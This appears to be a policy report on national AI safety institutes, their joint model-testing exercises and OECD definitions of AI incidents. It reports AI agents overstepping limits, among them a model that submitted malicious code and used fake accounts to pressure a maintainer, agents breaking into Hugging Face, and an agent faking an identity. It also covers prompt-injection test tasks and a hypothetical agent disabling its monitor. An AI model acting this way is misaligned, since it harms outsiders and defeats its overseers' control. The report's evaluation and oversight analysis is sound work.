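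Voluntary access has worked better than one might expect, partly because developers benefit from it. The institute's staff know about chemical weapons and hacking, can consult the intelligence agencies, and test for free. A developer that lets them in may learn about a flaw before its customers do. But a company that expects a bad result, or is racing a rival to release, has the strongest reason to give the testers less time or refuse them access, and these are the cases where testing matters most.

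The institute has no formal duty to receive reports of incidents at AI companies or to investigate them. Burnham wants international agreement on four "guardrails", one of which is that developers should report incidents quickly, but the government has not said that the reports should go to the institute. The institute has, however, investigated an incident of its own, after discovering in July 2026 that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. The institute published an incident report and tightened its security and monitoring. In October it released *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which examines why the model had behaved this way.

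That is encouraging evidence of the institute's skill, but weaker evidence of whether it could investigate a company, because here it ran the test and held the records itself. It also had to judge its own precautions, and an outside investigator might have judged them more harshly. Anthropic did separately analyse its model's behaviour.

### The US centre

The American institute opened at about the same time as the British one, and many more of the companies it tests are based in its own country, but it has much less money. It gets $10 million a year, the same as its first budget in March 2024, if the wiki article *US AI Safety Institute* is right about the earlier figure. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

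The centre's access to models has widened over the same period. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the two older agreements continue in a renegotiated form. Under the agreements, the government can evaluate models before their public release. Meta is not among the five companies. All of the agreements are voluntary, and none lets the centre veto a release. Because the centre has a flat budget and more than twice as many companies to cover, its work may now be limited more by staffing than by access to models.

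NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out six tasks for the centre, including writing voluntary guidelines, evaluating American and foreign systems, looking for backdoors in the foreign ones, and representing US interests abroad. None of the six tasks is to receive, record or investigate incidents.

The centre has nevertheless worked on how others should handle AI incidents. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan told NIST, "including CAISI", to help bring AI into the standards that organisations follow when a computer system fails or is attacked. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) repeated this instruction at a NIST workshop in May 2026, which more than 400 people attended. The agency's report on the workshop, announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), names monitoring, evidence collection and the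 sharing of incident information as areas for future work. It also calls for a clearer division of responsibilities between the companies that build models and those that use them.

In October 2026 the centre joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber security agency, CISA, in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers the whole course of an incident, from limiting what agents can reach to shutting them down and keeping the evidence. The ninth practice, voluntary like the rest, is to notify the government. Companies can send information about incidents and near misses to any of the three agencies, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

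A White House task force claimed a stronger role in the same month, declaring that AI companies must disclose incidents and describing this as a national security obligation. It specified no penalties, as Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design the reporting process. The people with the most practice in testing these models therefore work in a different department from the official who decides how the government will learn of the models' failures. That could work if the reports reach the testers quickly, but the government has not explained how they would. At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*.

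### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, and a unit within the office deals with safety. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but most of them were not testing frontier models, since the office also writes guidance, supports European AI companies and helps national authorities apply the AI Act.

The Act gives the office legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. The Commission, acting through the office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate an EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can include the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual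 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since August 2026.

The AI Office can evaluate a model when it doubts a company's compliance or suspects a risk, whereas voluntary testers such as the British institute often see models before release as a matter of routine. Companies may also be franker with researchers than with an authority that can fine them. Developers can turn down a voluntary test, though, while refusing the AI Office would break the law. The two kinds of access would work best together, with routine early tests for companies that cooperate and legal powers for those that do not, but no single institute in the Network clearly has both.

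The AI Office is also the only one of these bodies with a clear legal role in incidents, because developers of the most capable models must report serious ones to it. OpenAI notified EU authorities after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. However, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation of such an event. The office may therefore have to rely largely on the company's own account of what went wrong.

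### The smaller institutes, and those outside the Network

Among the smaller institutes, Japan's has done the most on incidents. Its incident response framework for AI systems, AI-IRS, starts from the premise that incidents will happen despite precautions. Ordinary response plans assume that engineers can work out why a system did something and then stop it. Japan AISI argues that both assumptions can fail with AI, and that an organisation which cannot tell how far a problem has spread may shut down far more than it needs to. The framework therefore focuses on how well people can observe and contain a system. This is useful advice for a hospital or bank that runs AI agents, but it does not give the institute a role in collecting incident reports. The institute's host agency has taken reports of computer viruses for decades, so Japan could draw on that experience if it wanted to add that role.

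Singapore and Canada have concentrated on research and testing methods. Singapore gave this work to an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had received S$50 million when it opened in 2022. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year, which is less than the American centre gets. South Korea placed its institute inside a government research organisation, and its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the science minister a legal basis for running it. This protects the institute from closure better than a ministerial announcement would, but does not by itself give it a right to inspect models. The published tasks of the three institutes do not include receiving or investigating incidents.

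INESIA has no separate legal existence. The French government used it to bring together bodies that already did related work, including ANSSI, the national cyber security agency. ANSSI responds to cyber attacks every day, so if an AI agent broke into a French ministry, experienced people would soon investigate, but they would treat it as an intrusion. Whether the lessons reached the people who test models would depend on how well INESIA's members communicate.

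Australia signed at Seoul and joined the Network well before it had an institute. It announced one in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding, and asked it to monitor and share information about AI's capabilities, risks and harms. This remit is the closest among the Network's members to the monitoring of harms that leaders mentioned at Seoul. But the institute cannot compel anyone to give it information, so it will have to rely on public sources and what companies volunteer. Kenya had no dedicated institute when it became a founding member. It has taken part in joint tests with other members, which is probably the cheapest way for a country without a large AI industry to build skills.

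China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government think tank on information technology. It seems to serve mainly as a point of contact for foreigners, while its members do their own testing. Some members also build models, so testers and developers are less clearly separated than in Britain or the United States. India announced an institute in January 2025 that distributes research among universities, and its governance guidelines later that year recommended a national database of AI incidents. Neither body is known to receive incident reports or investigate incidents. CnAISDA's absence from the Network matters more than this, because the other institutes have no routine way to compare results with people who can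 examine an unreleased Chinese model.

### Whether the renamings were a retreat

Two of the founding institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names within four months of each other. Kyle renamed the British one in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, changing "Safety" to "Security". He said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team, shared with the Home Office, to work on criminal uses of AI. The institute continued its work on chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks.

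In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that censorship and regulation had been presented as national security. He told it to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The center's mandate now also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", an unusual task for a body that tests those technologies for danger.

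The American institute's third name, adopted in the autumn of 2026, changed very little. Its current mission statement is the same as the one Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* page gives for CAISI, except that "SI", for "super intelligence", replaces "AI". According to *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026), President Trump and some technology executives had begun to prefer that term in an effort to improve the industry's image.

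Critics saw the changes of 2025 as a retreat, because an institute that stops looking for discrimination will find less of it, and discrimination already harms people who apply for jobs, loans and benefits. The governments that renamed the institutes were also telling companies that they wanted growth and lighter rules. Defenders replied that a small team does better work on a few severe risks than on every complaint about AI. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the American centre's focus on security vulnerabilities and on risks from both domestic and foreign models, but thought the harder problem was whether it would have enough resources and authority.

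The two governments narrowed the institutes' work to national security. Some defenders say the institutes narrowed it to what governments can measure, but this is only partly convincing. Bias is fairly easy to measure, since a researcher can send a model the same job application under different names and compare the answers. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon from start to finish, so evaluators rely on exam questions and harmless stand-ins for parts of the work. The focus on national security is defensible because few other public bodies can test for those dangers, while many can investigate discrimination, but it was a political choice as well as a technical one.

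Britain's institute still studies whether people can keep control of AI systems, which was central to the old "safety" agenda, so what followed there does not look much like a retreat. In November 2026 its warnings about loss of control reached the prime minister and then the public within two days. The American record is more worrying. The centre has kept issuing guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. But by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people expect this to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, while others fear that officials will soften its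 findings to suit the industry. Outsiders have little chance of telling which has happened without published results.

The narrower remit suits security incidents, such as an AI agent escaping from a test and breaking into a company. The British and American staff are among the few people in government who could understand the logs from such an incident. Bad medical advice from chatbots and wrongful benefits decisions fall largely outside both institutes' work.

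## Joint testing by the institutes' international network

Two institutes can test the same AI model and get different scores because, for example, one worded its questions better or cut the model off before it finished answering. Until they compare methods, a minister who hears both results can't know which to trust. Members of the International Network therefore run agreed tests on the same models and work out why their results differ. They have completed three joint testing exercises, the last in July 2025, and have since moved on to writing guidance.

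### The founding, and the loss of the word "safety"

The US commerce and state departments hosted the founding meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and the American institute became the first chair, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). The network still has only its ten founding members. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists research, testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development as its four priorities.

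The members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility. Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices. The donors kept control of this money. South Korea, for example, promised $1.8 million a year through its own institute's programme.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and adopted the network's current name. The United Kingdom became coordinator. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the new name reflects a long-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable evaluation, in place of a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks. Another reason for the change was that the British and American members had both dropped "safety"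 from their names earlier that year.

The members' language changed too. In San Francisco they wrote that they aimed to advance AI safety and minimise harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises the San Diego discussions, uses the word "safety" only in the Network's former name and says the purpose is to "build trust and support confident adoption". NIST wrote in February 2026 that the American centre takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Advice to report margins of error serves those goals about as well as any others, so the difference in language need not hinder the technical work.

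The members had concentrated on measurement from the start, so they did not give up safety testing for it. The table shows what they did in each exercise.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025: leaks and fraud | July 2025: cyber security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with extra runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |
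| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | One closed and one open model, both anonymous | Two open models, both anonymous |
| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 | Not varied |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | 156 tasks in each language | 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each |
| Grading | Comparison with known answers | One AI judge, then people | Two AI judges, and people | Whether the agent found a hidden string |

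### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, members recognised that at least two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart. They accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run a test together.

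Even so, the results differed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the American team scored the model at 96.4% and the British team at 94.8%, but Singapore's first result was 89.9%. The teams shared their code and reviewed the model's answers together. They found that their programs used different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text and set different limits on how much the model could write. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

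The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, shows how far the wording of a prompt can move a score. The model reads a passage and answers questions about it, including some that the passage does not answer. The score, called F1, combines precision (P), the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct one, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

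If the correct answer is "Treaty of Paris" and the model outputs "1783 Treaty of Paris", precision is 3/4, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.86. When the passage contains no answer, the model gets credit only if it declines to answer.

The three teams tested the same model on the same benchmark, but their scores differed by up to 9.4 points. The British team gave the model brief instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four worked examples, and it scored 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving the instructions, and it scored 82.7.

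None of the three teams made a mistake. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one is closer to what the model can do. The American score matters more for a dangerous skill, because a determined attacker will also spend time on the prompt. But readers can learn little from either score unless the institute also publishes the prompt it used.

In the third test, the American team asked questions in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages with less training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered the model's scores in the other languages. Members concluded that they needed native speakers, and several members could supply them.

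### Do safeguards work in ten languages?

Members presented the second exercise in Paris in February 2025, during the week of the AI Action Summit. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The exercise used prompts in languages including English, French, Japanese, Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a model into dropping its safeguards.

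Singapore's institute ran both models in all ten languages. A third model then rated each response as acceptable or not, and staff from the participating institutes rated the responses again in languages they knew. Where the two ratings differed, the human one counted.

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, generally by no more than 10 to 15 percentage points. The models did worst on jailbreaking, where at least one of them responded acceptably only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, the models scored about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in the best of the other languages.

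The AI judge was less reliable than these averages might suggest. It disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, though on fewer than 5% in four of the languages. Typically, the judge accepted a response because it opened with a warning, even though it then gave the harmful help. In one prompt, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what the test would need. The judge rated this acceptable, but the human reviewer did not. An institute that relied on the judge alone could find a ten-point gap between Japanese and English caused entirely by the judge.

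Translation also caused problems. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but assessed the answers under Canadian law. One prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt appeared to request something illegal but did not. Reviewers also disagreed with one another. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* notes that they found room for interpretation even within a single language, and recommends settling the grading criteria beforehand.

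### Agents that leak or defraud

The third exercise tested agents, which use tools and carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The Network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in detail.

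Singapore led the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The agents used simulated tools, so their actions could not affect anyone. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as getting hold of someone else's chat history. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained an instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. A third group of tasks was innocent but easy to get wrong, such as posting tweets from a file when one of them included a password.

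The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. In the previous exercise, which tested conversations instead of actions, the best results for particular kinds of harm were around 99%. Seah and colleagues take this as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, but warn that the two exercises used different models and topics.

The low pass rate also calls for caution because an agent could fail an innocent task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools. To pass, it had to complete the task safely or ask for clarification where needed. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks went wrong in execution, so a good part of the low pass rate may reflect limited ability. The French team concluded that a single pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret and wanted separate figures for each kind of situation, which seems right.

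The Farsi results show that a higher pass rate does not always mean better safeguards. On tasks involving sensitive information, the smaller model passed about 8 points more often in Farsi than in English. But when the Canadian reviewers read through what the agents had done, they found that both models often began the harmful task in Farsi and then failed to operate the tools. The reviewers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

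The numbers are also imprecise. If a model passes a proportion p of n tasks, and the tasks are a random sample, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 8 points either way. Many of the gaps between languages are no bigger than that. Each model also did the tasks only once in each language.

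The AI judges did worse than in the previous exercise. One disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% of the agents' actions and the other on about 28%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In another, a judge recorded an outright refusal even though it had noted that the agent had started on the harmful task. The judges were usually too lenient, though for Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than the human reviewers.

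Some agents seemed to notice that the situation was artificial. One invented an identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while calling the task an exercise and advising the user to act responsibly. It's hard to say what such an agent would do with a real form.

### Agents that hack

Britain led the cyber security half, in which two models attempted "capture the flag" problems. In these, an agent has to break into or decode something to find a hidden string of text. With the standard prompt, the models succeeded in 67.5% and 56.5% of attempts on a set called Intercode, but only 10.5% and 8.2% on Cybench, a set of professional-level problems. The choice of problems affected the scores more than anything else the testers varied.

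The testers took away some of the agents' tools, reworded the prompts, and changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Removing a tool made surprisingly little difference, because the agents found other ways to do the same work, such as running one programming language from inside another. Temperature had the clearest effect. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, Model E sent about 142% more distinct commands to its tools, but its average score fell by 39%. Most of the additional approaches it tried were bad. The other model, Model F, hardly changed, possibly because other settings limited its randomness.

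The summary of key findings and the British institute's shorter account both swap these two models. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the detailed analysis consistently points to Model E, but it could mislead anyone who reads only the summary. Outsiders can't repeat the test to check which version is correct because the models are anonymous.

The testers also found faults in the test. In one task, the agent was instructed to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed as a direct result. On Intercode, a keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A more capable agent would probably have worked around many of these problems, but an evaluator who saw only the score might have underestimated the models' hacking ability.

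The testers ran each problem ten times. On Intercode, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the problems, and Model E did so for 49%. A single attempt at each problem would therefore have missed much of what the models could do. After about five attempts, further ones did little to reduce the uncertainty.

When the testers doubled the token limit, the amount of text an agent may read and write on a problem, the agents solved almost nothing extra, but this finding may already be out of date. Seah and colleagues cautioned that more capable models might behave differently, and the Network's guidance a year later points evaluators to British research in which higher token limits raised success rates in cyber tasks. An institute that had copied the 2025 limit without checking it could have underestimated what newer models can do.

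The Network doesn't appear to have run a fourth exercise for all its members. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has since published a joint evaluation with South Korea of whether agents leak data during routine tasks. Two institutes can work faster than ten and may be enough to catch errors like the mislabelled file. But the members as a group have published no shared results on any model from the past year.

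### The American absence from two exercises

The American institute helped to run the first exercise, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources does not list it among the participants in the second (*Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025) or the third (*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The other nine members took part in both. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries, but the two evaluation reports name nine participants, including the EU.

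The lists give no reason. A new administration took office in Washington three weeks before the Paris presentation, which may have contributed, although much of the work must have been done before it took office. The United States stayed in the Network, and its centre hosted the San Diego meeting. The centre also contributed indirectly to the third exercise, in which testers used a version of Cybench that it had written.

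The other members therefore had American tools and methods, but they may have missed experience with American developers' unreleased models, since only the British institute had comparable access. As far as the reports show, all the models in the three exercises were already available to the public. Law and trust partly explain this, since a developer that lets one government examine an unreleased model has not agreed to show it to nine others.

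### From shared tests to shared guidance

In February 2026 the Network published eight points on which its members agreed, several of which follow fairly directly from the exercises. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, match the test settings to that purpose, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should also check transcripts for faults, give estimates of uncertainty, and consider other languages and cultures. The remaining two points, on reporting, are that each evaluation needs its own description and that a non-specialist should be able to follow the main findings.

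Few scientists would object to any of this, which is perhaps why ten governments could agree on it. The five questions they left open are harder:

- whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm
- what to prioritise when money and time are short
- what to publish and what to keep secret
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system as well as the model inside it.

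Members have since published their own answers to some of these questions. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Singapore, Canada and France wrote three of these answers, and the EU AI Office's safety unit has also contributed to the series. The answers are the views of individual members and do not bind the others.

The Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and grade the results with software. It builds on draft guidance from NIST, so the American centre had considerable influence on it, although it missed two of the exercises.

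The most useful advice in *Best Practice* is to divide the questions into three separate sets. Otherwise, an evaluator who keeps rewording a prompt until the score goes up, and then reports that score, has partly fitted the prompt to those particular questions. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for a first look and 146 to try out prompts and settings, and keep 50 unseen until the end for the reported score. Using fewer questions makes that score less precise. By the same formula as before, a score of 50% on those 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

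The document also deals with most of the problems that came up in the exercises. Evaluators should:

- check AI judges against human verdicts on a representative sample
- keep complete logs, with the model version and every setting
- try a small run before a large one
- look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online
- report any signs that the model knew it was being tested.

If an institute had followed these rules in 2024, Singapore's low maths score would probably have come to light within days.

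The gaps are large, though. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what the guidance does not cover: agents, red-teaming, propensity evaluations (which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), studies of how much a model helps a person do something, and how to interpret results. The omitted evaluations are the ones most relevant to an agent that breaks out of a test or a chatbot that coaches a would-be poisoner. The members chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them. That order is sensible for teaching, but it leaves the urgent evaluations until later. The AI Security Institute says that agents will get particular attention in the next round.

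The network's change of name seems to match a change in its work. In 2025 the members tested AI systems for risks such as fraud, data leaks and hacking, and in 2026 they wrote about how to measure capabilities well. Good measurement helps with safety, and the 2025 exercises had shown that the members badly needed it, but it does not replace testing for dangers.

### What became of the British and American tests before release

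The closest cooperation took place outside the Network. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before release, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and then OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, counted the Anthropic test among the first real signs of collaboration, but already asked whether doubts about the American institute's future would hold that collaboration back.

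Separate national arrangements have largely replaced those joint reports. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through its own tests before release, but they warn that its access to models has been under threat. The American centre has agreements with five developers. In August 2026 the White House added a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

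The White House is not publishing its framework for evaluating frontier models, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Some test questions can reasonably be kept secret. But if the methods stay secret too, then, as before the first exercise, the institutes can't tell whether a British and an American result mean the same thing unless officials share the details privately. The two institutes still work together on methods, and *Best Practice* cites a paper they wrote together on analysing test logs.

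### Shared assessment without shared testing

Two other international efforts assess AI without testing it. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the scientific report that governments agreed at Bletchley to support. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, the British institute provides its secretariat, and about a hundred experts contribute. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report reviews existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work.

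The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They are to summarise the evidence each year without recommending policies, and their remit excludes military AI. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026.

These bodies reach countries that the Network does not, including China, and a government with no institute of its own can use their reports. But their experts depend on what others publish. If an institute finds that a new model can plan an attack on a water system and tells only the developer and its own ministers, the finding won't appear in either body's reports. The public repository planned in the Paris Call could help with less sensitive results.

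### Incident monitoring

Although the Network's founding text builds on the Seoul Statement of Intent, incidents are not among its four priorities. None of the Network's main outputs since then deals with monitoring incidents. The three exercises, the statement on risk assessment, the eight points of agreement and *Best Practice* are all about finding out what a model might do.

The members could reasonably say that this was never their job. Their expertise is in testing, most of them have no legal right to a company's records, and a group of ten with a rotating coordinator and no known staff of its own would struggle to respond to an emergency at the weekend. Still, some of their work would be useful in investigating incidents. In the cyber security exercise, several institutes divided up the logs of the same agents and looked for points where the agents had got stuck, made things up or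 run into a fault in the test. Investigators have to do much the same after a real incident. The members could practise by giving each institute the same set of logs from a past incident and comparing their conclusions about what happened.

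## Defining and counting AI incidents

The leaders who met at Seoul in May 2024 did not define the incidents they might monitor, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that agrees on common standards for economic policy, published a definition that month. A shared definition makes national totals comparable and helps officials who see a new kind of failure search another country's files for earlier cases. Hoefer adds that officials need a shared way of describing what went wrong before they can decide how to respond.

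### What the OECD counts as an incident

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, distinguish actual from potential harm. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. An AI hazard is a similar event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda recognise four kinds of harm and apply stricter criteria to serious incidents.

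| Harm to | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Any injury or harm to health, including mental health | Death or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Disruption that is both serious and irreversible |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | A serious violation or breach |
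| Property, communities or the environment | Any harm | Serious harm |

An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A serious hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, experts and officials discussed these definitions for more than 18 months. The expert group's co-chairs included officials from the European Commission, NIST and the White House. The definition of a serious incident closely follows the wording of the EU's AI Act.

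The definition of an incident is very broad. Financial loss counts as harm to property, and misinformation and hate speech count as breaches of rights. Deliberate misuse also counts. Training a model on text in breach of copyright could be an incident, even before anyone has used the model. There is no minimum size, so a scam that costs one person £50 is an incident.

The OECD's definition of an AI incident leaves out failures that harm nobody. If an AI agent switches off the software that monitors it, and an engineer notices an hour later and stops it before it causes harm, the event counts only as a hazard. People who worry about losing control of AI would still want to know about it.

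A disruption counts as a serious incident on its own only if it is both serious and irreversible. If an AI system cut off a city's electricity for two days, engineers could restore the supply, so the event would qualify only if it also did serious harm to people, property or the community. Legal reporting thresholds often depend on the word "serious", but Perset and Aranda leave its meaning to each jurisdiction, so two governments could use the same definition and still disagree about a particular case.

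The hazard category has the opposite problem of leaving out very little. Perset and Aranda include near misses and AI-related risks that could lead to incidents, but they don't say how likely the harm has to be. A robotaxi that stops a few centimetres from a child is a hazard, and so, arguably, is a plan to put robotaxis on the road next year. Only the near miss produces logs that an investigator can use to learn why it happened.

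American agencies defined incidents differently in their voluntary guidance of October 2026. According to Hoefer, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. The agencies exclude cases where an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. They separately define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agent that switched off its monitoring would therefore probably be an incident under the American guidance but a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The OECD would count a deepfake scam as an incident, but it is not a control incident because the software did what the fraudster wanted.

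### The common reporting framework

A definition settles which events to count, but officials also need to record the same facts about each one. In February 2025 the OECD published a standard form for this. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible fields from four existing sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, an OECD portal on product recalls and two incident databases. They kept the 10 fields that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 others they thought essential, for a total of 29.

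| Subject | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| The report | Title; description; how the AI system is related to the incident; who is submitting the report; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Harm | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone used the system wrongly or in an unintended way |
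| People and planet | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; which of the OECD's AI principles are relevant |
| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; how widely the system was in use |
| Data | None | Link to the training data |
| Model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction between several AI systems |
| Task | None | What the system was doing; how much it could do without a human |
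| Other | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

Only seven fields are mandatory. The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional because the OECD wants anyone to be able to submit a report, and a bank customer wrongly refused a loan by a program may not know which model the bank uses. But an official who receives two reports of a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine, both without a date or a product name, can't tell whether they describe the same event. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more fields mandatory, which would be sensible on any form meant for developers.

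The form also fits deployed products better than models under development. Its options for how widely a system was in use range from a pilot project to deployment across several countries, so a developer whose model misbehaved during training would have to tick "other". The framework covers what a report should contain but leaves each country to decide who must file one and how quickly.

The OECD has "encouraged" national authorities to test the framework, and its policy database entry, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, lists it as active and non-binding. No government is publicly known to have adopted it as its official form. The main user so far is the OECD itself, which tags entries in its own monitor with some of the same fields. For now, a language model fills in most of the fields from news reports. In early December 2026, 22 months after publication, the OECD was still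 developing a way for the public to submit reports on the form.

### How a news story becomes an entry

The OECD's monitor finds its incidents in the press and sorts them automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in five steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes in events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
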